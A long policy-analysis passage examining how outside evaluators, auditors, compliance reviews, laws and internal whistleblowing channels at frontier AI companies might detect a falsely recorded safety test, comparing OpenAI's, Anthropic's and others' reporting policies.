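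METR has also tried a lighter method. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, covering 16 February to 16 March, of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. They answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the answers contained information missing from public documents. The companies let METR publish the report without their approval, although readers can't see every place where it leaves out supporting context.

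Comparing four companies by questionnaire takes far less effort than visiting them, but a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a skipped test that was logged as done. The person answering would check the log and reply in good faith that the team had run the test.

### How long, when and on what terms

Most of the pilots' limits came from their agreements, and different agreements could remove some of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out the options for a developer and an evaluator. The last column applies each option to the skipped test.

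| Choice | Options | What it would mean for the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A fixed period; until the evaluator has answered agreed questions; continuous | In a fixed period, the evaluator may have to leave before a partner's files arrive |
| Timing | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | The developer is unlikely to choose the week after a false entry |
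| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | A right to request more records lets her follow up an unexpected explanation |
| Publication | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | Only a detailed report shows readers why she thinks the test never ran |
| Escalation | No agreed procedure; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; government | She needs a way around anyone who approved the launch |

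The paper recommends continuous assessment, because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Some regulators in other industries already work this way. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and a US banking regulator has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. However, few organisations can do this work for AI, and evaluators who spend years beside the same colleagues may grow reluctant to embarrass them. One partial remedy for this reluctance is to have the evaluation organisation's off-site staff review the findings.

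Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, the paper suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after events such as a serious incident, a jump in capabilities or the failure of a safety control. Developers and evaluators could add a credible allegation of a false safety record to that list. But if evaluators inspect only after reports, a manager who sees a review start a week after an employee complains can infer that somebody talked. Managers can infer much less when evaluators are always on site or sometimes visit unannounced. Nuclear and food inspectors already make unannounced visits, but an AI developer might find them harder to arrange, since it may need to vet the visitors and prepare secure computers for them.

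Under the proposed standard, evaluators would get the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. They would also get anything else relevant that they ask for, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. This would help a great deal with the skipped test, because if the company refused to show the computing records for a single launch, the evaluator could report both the refusal and the explanation.

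An agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only what the review was for and when it took place. The paper notes that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, which is probably true. But a company is more likely to use it after a bad result, so a review that ends without published findings should worry outsiders a little. The paper recommends a stricter arrangement, in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and developers can redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others.

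The paper does not settle how serious a finding must be before the evaluator escalates it. For falsified records, a simple rule might be that the evaluator tells the board about any good evidence that someone knowingly recorded a safety test that nobody ran. This would apply even if the model later passes the test, because the board relies on the same records for every other launch. The evaluator would normally tell the senior employee responsible for safety first, unless that person approved the launch.

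### How confident an auditor can be

An auditor who reports finding no sign of a skipped test may have searched the computing records or only read a summary that the company wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column illustrates what an auditor might say about the skipped test.

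| Level | How the audit works | What an auditor might say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns a particular system | "The results we received are consistent with a completed test." |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | "We searched the records, interviewed the team and found no trace of the test." |
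| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still; not yet feasible | "We checked that the records themselves were reliable and complete." |
| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | "The company could not have hidden or invented a test of this kind." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit could easily miss the skipped test, because the company would be supplying a false record, whether by mistake or on purpose. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of catching an engineer who ticked a box by mistake, but might still miss deliberate deception by the company, which no auditor can promise to detect until AAL-4 becomes feasible.

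They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, and not only its models. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

Audit findings would remain valid only under specified conditions and would lapse automatically when those conditions stopped holding. This is sensible for a finding such as "the company runs its required tests before every launch", which could become false at the next launch. But a finding that nobody ran a particular test in March doesn't expire. An auditor should distinguish between these two kinds of finding, or a company might claim that a software update had made an embarrassing one obsolete.

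Many of the paper's 48 listed authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessments, including METR, so they stand to gain somewhat from more auditing. They openly acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Their proposed remedies include an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This overseer would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

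### Compliance reviews, laws and pledges

The audit that best fits the case of the skipped test is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The 2025 paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, examines these reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* draws on it to describe two practical problems: reviews take up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers, and employees may withhold information from reviewers or alter it.

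A compliance review is only as demanding as the framework it checks against, so a developer that made vague promises could pass easily. An embedded assessment can find a dangerous weakness whether or not any rule mentions it, as METR did at Anthropic. Ideally, a reviewer would do both and report weak rules separately from violations.

Some laws and codes now require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that part of the law. An annual audit is slow compared with the pace of launches. If a team skipped a test before launching a model in January and the auditor arrived in December, the model would have been in use for most of a year. The developer also chooses its auditor, so it could look for a lenient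 one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. This testing mainly produces technical findings, so it would be unlikely to reveal that a company had skipped a test.

Two companies have promised to go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a team with ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact material for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality reasons, but could not remove a finding because it looked bad. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like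 access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes only Anthropic's arrangement as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit to hosting evaluators.

Outsiders can check these pledges by asking each company who the evaluators are, when they started, what their agreement allows them to see, and when they will publish their first report. METR's six days at OpenAI don't count towards OpenAI's pledge because they came before it. A chief executive's pledge can change, as Anthropic's promise to pause development did, so the agreement with the evaluators is a stronger assurance than the announcement. It would be stronger still if it covered what happens when the company wants the evaluators to leave.

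### Do the remedies answer the objections?

Developers' most obvious objection is that evaluators will see trade secrets. Evaluators might also overhear conversations unrelated to the review, or later take a job with a competitor. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in patent cases. Under a model order from a federal court in California, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer, take no copies away, and have every inspection logged. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests similar controls for AI evaluators, along with a waiting period before they can join a competitor. These controls seem good enough for the skipped test, which involves few real secrets. The objection is stronger when evaluators need to see how a company trains its models, because they will remember some of what they learn.

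If the company supplies the evaluator's laptop, logs her searches and has a lawyer review her notes, it can work out what she suspects and perhaps who told her. The company may not mention this risk, so the agreement should specify who may read those logs. A small security team could watch for stolen files without passing her list of interviews to the managers she is investigating.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's report can become evidence against the company, as happened to the bank Capital One when a federal court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the company about a legal demand for the report, where the law allows, and to ask the court to restrict who sees the material. These steps only limit who reads the report, and the paper concedes that developers will largely have to accept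 the remaining risk. It also concedes that voluntary assessments create this risk for companies that agree to them and spare those that refuse. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory rather than abandoning them, since a company that has broken its safety rules shouldn't be able to avoid the consequences by making sure nobody records the violations.

Evaluators may also go easy on a company they depend on. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It depends on companies more for access than for money. METR says in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more trustworthy,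 but it shows that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent.

Evaluators will still want the company to invite them back even if they take the usual precautions of disclosing their financial ties, rotating between companies, keeping control of their reports and refusing any payment that depends on the result. A law that requires audits helps somewhat, because the company can't respond to a harsh report by ending audits, but it can still hire someone else next time. Letting a regulator or an independent body choose the auditor would prevent that, although finding enough qualified people might take a while.

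A company that knows when evaluators are coming could prepare the documents, brief the staff and present its best-run team. Unannounced visits make this harder, and continuous access works even better because a company can't keep up a pretence all year. A manager can rewrite a summary in an afternoon, but to fake a skipped test he would need a job record, output files and messages with matching dates from several months earlier. Evaluators should therefore spend their limited time on records that the company produced automatically, and choose the sample themselves. OpenAI's selection of transcripts changed between visits, which shows how much the choice of sample matters even when nobody is trying to deceive.

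The strongest remaining objection is that staff may censor themselves. They may say less when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations to a channel the evaluator can't read. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says the company told him it was over how he communicated with METR, has probably made this worse. Even if OpenAI turns out to be right about him, employees who don't know which communications were off limits will probably share less with evaluators than they're allowed to.

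Private interviews help only if the manager can't tell who asked for one. If the evaluator interviews everyone on the launch team, using the same questions and taking about the same time, the manager has no reason to single anyone out. The company could also state in writing that staff may answer any question within the scope of the assessment, and that it won't discipline them for an honest answer. The evaluator could send every employee a copy before the interviews. The promise would have to cover mistakes about what was in scope, because a nervous employee is most likely to worry about those.

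### When an employee confides in an evaluator

Some employees will tell an evaluator more than they have told anyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, again drawing on Homewood and colleagues, warns that informal conversations on site may bring out concerns that staff have not raised with management. It presents this partly as a risk to the developer's secrets, but it is also one of the best reasons to work on site when checking whether the company follows its rules.

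Suppose an engineer tells the evaluator over lunch that nobody ran the test. She could handle it as follows:

1. Before he goes into detail, she tells him what she can and can't keep confidential. Her agreement may require her to report serious risks to the company, and she may not be able to protect his name if a court demands her notes.
2. She asks how he knows, who else could know, and which record would show it.
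3. She keeps his name off the company's laptop and messaging system, and agrees with him on a safer way to talk, within the rules she has accepted.
4. She looks for the evidence without pointing to him. A request for one test record from one launch, made the day after their lunch, would give him away. A request for every required test at the last six launches would bring her the same file among many others.
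5. If the job is missing, she reports what she found in the records. She mentions that an employee told her only if he agrees and it adds something.

The last step also produces better evidence. The engineer's account could be mistaken or malicious, but the evaluator has now looked for herself, so her finding doesn't depend on it. If she finds the test job and its output files, dated before the launch, she can tell him and perhaps spare him and his manager a painful dispute.

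An evaluator who hears a concern from an employee may have no right to investigate it. At OpenAI, the questions agreed with METR did not cover the company's safeguards or its conduct of the investigation. If an employee had told METR's team that a manager had ignored a warning, the team would have had no agreed way to follow this up, and OpenAI could have redacted it from the report. An evaluator in that position can ask the company to widen the scope, though she should keep the request general enough to protect her source. If the company refuses, she can suggest that the employee speak to a lawyer or a support organisation. She should suggest this early in any case, because she is not his lawyer and telling her may not count as a protected disclosure, which is a report that his employer cannot legally punish him for making.

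A promise of confidentiality also needs an exception for immediate danger. If the engineer says a model is about to launch with a critical safeguard switched off, the evaluator can't spend a month disguising her interest in it. She should tell him at the start that she will raise an urgent threat immediately and try to leave his name out.

If the company does nothing about a serious finding, the evaluator has a process concern of her own. Laws that protect the developer's employees may not cover her, and her confidentiality agreement may be stricter than theirs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators be free to take reasonable concerns about serious risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities, without retaliation from the developer or from their own organisation. An evaluator needs protection from her own organisation because it may want to keep her quiet if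 it fears losing access to the developer. Confidentiality agreements would need an explicit exception for such reports. The paper notes that the exception may be hard to define and that developers may worry about the added liability. The parties could at least agree in advance on the clearest cases, such as a falsified safety record that the board has known about for a month and not corrected.

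## Internal reporting channels

Employees who find a false safety record are more likely to tell a manager or fill in a form on the company's hotline than to tell an evaluator, whom most of them will never meet. Most AI companies haven't fully published their process for handling these reports.

### How a sound channel would handle the skipped test

Suppose the employee reports the skipped test anonymously, through an online form. A sound channel would take his report through these steps:

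1. The form gives him a case number and a password, so he can return later to answer questions without giving his name. It also works on his own phone, because a work laptop might record the visit.
2. The compliance team acknowledges the report within a few days. An employee who hears nothing may give up or go to a journalist.
3. The team finds out who approved the launch, who made the test record and who manages them. It then gives the case to an investigator who doesn't answer to any of them.
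4. Before anyone on the launch team hears about the case, the investigator copies the computing logs, the test record's edit history and the team's messages. She also asks the IT department to stop deleting old ones.
5. She looks for the missing test job, interviews the whole launch team, and writes down what the framework required, what people did, who knew, and what risk followed.
6. Someone with the power to withdraw the model or delay the next launch decides what to do and records the reasons. This should not be the person who approved the original launch.
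7. The compliance team tells the employee what the investigator found and what will change. It can leave out private matters, such as how the company disciplined a colleague.
8. If he thinks she missed something, he can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, such as a board committee.
9. A few months later, and again after the next pay review, the compliance team checks whether he has lost pay or duties since he reported. If it still doesn't know who he is, it has to check everyone who worked on the launch.

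If the model hasn't launched yet, the compliance team may also have to ask for a delay as soon as the investigator has secured the records, because an answer that takes 30 days would come too late for a launch in seven.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January. In July OpenAI was still showing that version on its website.

The policy divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's own policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. AI safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. The skipped test was misconduct if someone knowingly recorded it as run, but probably only a safety concern if an engineer ticked a box by mistake. The employee often can't tell which, because he doesn't know whether the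 engineer realized the test hadn't been run.

OpenAI promises an investigation only for misconduct. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team works with subject experts to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they did, or refer the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says in the policy that this review is not a formal investigation.

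| Stage | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Assignment | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| Inquiry | Documents and interviews | A review of how the company made the decision |
| Feedback | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and later the outcome | Notice that the review has ended |
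| Appeal | None described | None described |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain types of concern | None described |

This kind of review suits disagreements about judgement. If a researcher thinks a week of testing was too short, and the leadership has heard her arguments and disagrees, an investigator couldn't settle the matter by reading the logs. The review is much less suited to the skipped test, because the executives who approved that launch may have followed every step correctly while relying on a false record. The reviewers would notice only if they checked the record themselves.

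An employee in this position would therefore be wise to describe the false entry as possible misconduct and say where to find it. He doesn't need proof, because OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct "may have occurred".

#### AIWI's assessment

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had sent OpenAI a critique of the old one. The new policy is 13 pages long, while the old one, published in October 2024, was three. AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it received the critique, so some of these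 changes would probably have happened anyway.

The count of 8 doesn't separate significant improvements from partial ones. For example, AIWI had worried that OpenAI's lawyers controlled the old process. OpenAI has now put the compliance team in charge. AIWI counts this as only a partial fix because OpenAI doesn't explain how independent that team is from the lawyers, HR or executives. AIWI also praises the deadlines of 2 business days and 30 days without mentioning that OpenAI sets them only for misconduct.

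AIWI lists several other gaps. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Only staff in the European Union are promised that OpenAI will ask for their consent before revealing their identity more widely. The policy mentions former employees only in its EU appendix, although the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had asked for a channel open to current and former staff.

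The investigation process also has weak points. OpenAI doesn't include preserving records in the steps it describes, though it treats failing to keep records under a legal hold (an order not to delete them) as misconduct. At the end, the investigator presents the findings to "the appropriate manager", and they agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case but doesn't mention checking again at this stage, when a manager who wanted the launch to go ahead could do the most damage.

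#### Promises not to retaliate

OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Without an exclusion like this, nobody who had filed a report could be given a bad review. But a manager who wanted to punish an employee for a report would presumably call the punishment performance management. The compliance team could test that explanation by comparing the employee's ratings before and after the report with those of colleagues who did similar work.

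AIWI warns that such promises may also be unenforceable. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them for almost any reason, and an internal policy doesn't normally change that. An employee who sued would need to rely on a statute.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, the month of the revised policy, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee and was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. The timing is suspicious, but it would look much the same if both the concerns and the misconduct were real.

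The dismissal of the three safety researchers in the autumn exposed a related problem. Under the policy, Compliance and Security are among the teams that may investigate misconduct, which includes disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission. A team that receives an employee's concern could therefore also investigate that employee for a leak. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals began with a leak investigation.

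Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. AIWI's founder Karl Koch and two co-authors are unconvinced. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) recounts that Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally clicked on an executive's email and reported it within minutes. If the click was part of the reason for her dismissal, colleagues will hesitate to admit their own mistakes.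 OpenAI says the breach of trust went beyond what the three dismissed researchers described.

A company could reduce this problem by asking someone outside those teams to approve any discipline against an employee who has recently raised a concern. The reviewer would see both files and could ask whether the company had treated similar leaks the same way.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

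Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on how staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reporting policy doesn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool that research partners also seem able to use.

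AIWI describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous, because three months earlier California had passed a law on internal reporting channels that was about to take effect.

Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy, the officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. If he had approved a launch based on a false test record, an employee who reported the record would be asking him to investigate his own decision. In December, the only exception was for reports about the officer himself, which went to Anthropic's president.

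Version 3.4 of the scaling policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, deals with much of this conflict. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a board member and the chief executive's sister, so the company could meet that requirement without involving an outside director.

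Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document both the report and the findings, but its scaling policy sets no specific deadline. Anthropic also commits to updating the board quarterly on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and to telling the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. OpenAI gives more discretion to its compliance team, which escalates safety concerns to the board's committee "as appropriate".

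The drawback of Anthropic's channel is that it depends on a rule the company can change. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the channel might no longer have covered a report that the company was developing a model without adequate safeguards. An employee could still raise the concern elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can't read the rules that would apply.

The skipped test would probably be covered, because Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that describe its models' test results, and a false record could end up in one. The company shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice the error, and it would be harder to guess which of them had reported it.

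Outsiders may eventually learn how well the channel works. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. That review should cover how Anthropic handled reports. AIWI notes that Anthropic has already given METR some informal information about how often staff use the channel.

### What the other companies have published

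In July 2025 AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign now backed by more than 35 signatories, including academics and former AI staff. In the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks developers to publish first their full whistleblowing policies, and then evidence of how well those policies work. AIWI argues that reporting procedures contain no trade secrets. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

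OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the campaign's six target companies, had each published a policy by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published fragments at most, and none seems to have released a full policy since. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Future of Life Institute's average score, November 2025 |
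|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but not its internal whistleblowing policies | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | A full policy, first published in October 2024 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 |
| Meta | Fragments at most | 2.2 |
| xAI | Fragments at most | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | A passage in its safety framework | Not rated |

The scores come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scores individual items up to 10. The top three averages are almost the same, but the companies differ widely on some items. Anthropic and Google each got 10 for the range of people they protect, while OpenAI got 3. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find, while Google got 2 and Anthropic got 0. The institute gave these scores before Anthropic published anything and before OpenAI's revision,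 so both companies might do better now. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's newer grades, which put Anthropic first with a C+. Those grades cover each company's safety work as a whole, so they can't be used to rank reporting channels.

The best available evidence about companies that keep their policies private is their own answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute. The institute asked whether the people in charge of whistleblowing could investigate independently, even when a report involved senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest answer on the form, so the answers don't help an employee choose between them.

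Other answers were more informative, partly because some companies admitted weaknesses. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, so an employee who reported a skipped test would have to show that skipping it was illegal. In California, a large developer may now break the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI said its old policy set no deadlines, and it has since added some. Google DeepMind claimed the strictest timetable, with acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. It said that people who report concerns can escalate them inside or outside the company if it misses a deadline. Outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the policy's text. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports in less than 7 days, but its published policy sets no deadline for an outcome and gives no right to escalate if a deadline is missed.

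Neither AIWI's campaign nor the institute's ratings cover Microsoft. The passage in Microsoft's framework promises anonymity and protection from retaliation but doesn't specify who would investigate a report about the framework.

No frontier developer publishes regular figures on what happens to the reports it receives. Publishing such figures is fairly common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

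A count of reports alone would be easy to misread. If a company with 3,000 staff received three reports in a year, it might have had very few problems, or its staff might have been afraid to report them. If an anonymous survey also found that 60 people had seen something they thought they should report, readers would know that at most about 1 in 20 of them had used the channel. AIWI suggests several other useful figures, such as the share of reports that are anonymous and the share of reporters who later left the company. The board ought to find out why if half of last year's reporters had left.

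### What California requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report, in good faith, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. It must also tell staff about their rights.

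The law entitles the reporter to monthly updates during an investigation, but OpenAI's policy commits the company to only one before the outcome. AIWI found that the policy also omits the quarterly reports, the annual notice to staff and a separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, since the law applies whether or not the policy repeats it. But an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect a second update and might assume the company had dropped the case.

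Quarterly reports help directors notice a pattern, such as three complaints about the same team, but they are too slow for a single urgent case. If an employee reported the skipped test in early January, the directors would not learn of it until the end of March, after a model due in February had launched.

The law also protects fewer people than its supporters first wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices that the test job never ran might not, even though she has the best evidence. OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the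 company treats all its employees as covered.

AI companies have not consistently supported laws that protect whistleblowers. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic did support SB 53. The trade-secret argument is weak against a duty to run an internal channel, because the report stays inside the company.

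### What is known about internal reporting

The most useful numbers on internal reporting come from finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful case. About 75% of those who received awards in fiscal 2021 had first raised the matter inside their organisation, according to the SEC annual report that AIWI cites. All of them also went to the regulator, so the figure doesn't cover employees who reported a problem internally and saw the company fix it. It does suggest that many people who report externally tried their employer first.

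AIWI also cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. AIWI had earlier given a figure of 95% for cases the SEC documented. AIWI adds that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It might, but the 90% figure doesn't show this, because most people report internally first.

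Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 900 to their company and 100 directly to a regulator. If employers punish one in ten of each group, they punish 90 internal reporters and 10 of the others. Internal reporters then make up 90% of those punished, even though both routes are equally risky. If the employees had instead split evenly between the two routes, the same 90% would mean that internal reporters were punished nine times as often as those who went to a regulator.

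| Share of all reporters who went to the company first | Their risk of retaliation, compared with those who went straight outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

The SEC's 75% covers only people who won awards, while the retaliation cases can also include people who reported to the company and never contacted the SEC. The true share of internal reporters is therefore probably higher than 75%, but nobody seems to know by how much, so the figure doesn't establish that internal reporting is three times as dangerous. Internal reporting probably does carry some extra risk, since a manager can't punish an employee for a report he doesn't know about, and a confidential tip to a regulator is easier to keep from him than a complaint to the compliance team.

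There is better evidence on whether internal reports help companies. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. AIWI quotes its finding that more reports were "associated with fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits".

One explanation is that reports let companies fix problems before anyone sues. Another is that staff at well-run companies both trust the hotline and break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves may achieve little. The association would look much the same either way. But it is evidence against the assumption that a company with many reports must be a bad one, and executives who are nervous about publishing their numbers could cite it.

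In an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered over 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in that result. Accountants can also add up the losses from fraud afterwards, whereas a skipped safety test may do no visible harm for years. An AI company's hotline could therefore be very good at catching false expense claims but still miss most false test records.

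#### Surveys of AI staff

There seems to be no published survey of staff at frontier developers that states its sample and has a clear method. AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders and reports that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and a former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on the procedures. Companies could fix this cheaply by training everyone. AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to or how it found them, so the accounts are useful mainly as a list of things to check.

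In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much more dramatic number, that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety concern. The number comes from a study by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, and is weak evidence. The question covered safety, capability or accuracy concerns, so someone who didn't correct an exaggerated sales chart would count as staying silent. "AI workers" could also mean anyone from researchers at OpenAI to people at a small firm that builds chatbots. The reasons people gave, including fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%), are plausible but don't show that the 82% is accurate.

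A developer could get a far better answer by having an outside body survey its whole technical staff. That body could ask staff whether they had seen a safety record they believed was false, whether they had reported it, and what happened next. The garbling method from the Bangladeshi factories would make it safer to answer honestly.

### Whether to report internally first

The main argument for reporting to the company first is speed. A compliance officer can open the computing logs in an afternoon and ask to delay a launch, whereas a regulator may take months to get the logs. Colleagues also know enough to spot an innocent explanation. OpenAI makes this point in its policy, calling the resolution of safety concerns a "high context endeavor" and encouraging staff to raise them in ordinary discussions. If the employee is wrong, an internal report does the least harm to the people he suspects.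 It also avoids any dispute about whether he has revealed a trade secret, one of executives' main worries about whistleblowing.

Transformer also cites a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers and says almost all of them tried an official channel before going to the press. He would not have met employees whose companies listened to them, but his experience suggests that a company with a working channel would hear about most problems before a newspaper did.

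The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department. In a passage that AIWI quotes, it points out that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". They also have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. A lawyer who learns of a false test record may advise the company to correct it, as the employee wants, but may also start preparing the company's defence against the employee.

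Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court, makes this worse. If the employee loses his job and sues, he has to show that the people who dismissed him knew about his report. But if they discussed it only with the company's lawyers, the company may be able to withhold those conversations. AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't do this. The law can also favour employees who report outside the company. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report a securities violation only to their employer.

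Neither argument holds for every report. AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management doesn't know about the problem, and whether fixing it would suit the company's commercial interests. If an engineer ticked the box by mistake after a launch that went well, leadership would probably want to know, so an internal report is the sensible choice. If a vice-president told her to tick it so that the launch could go ahead, the report may go to people who already know about the problem and want to keep it hidden.

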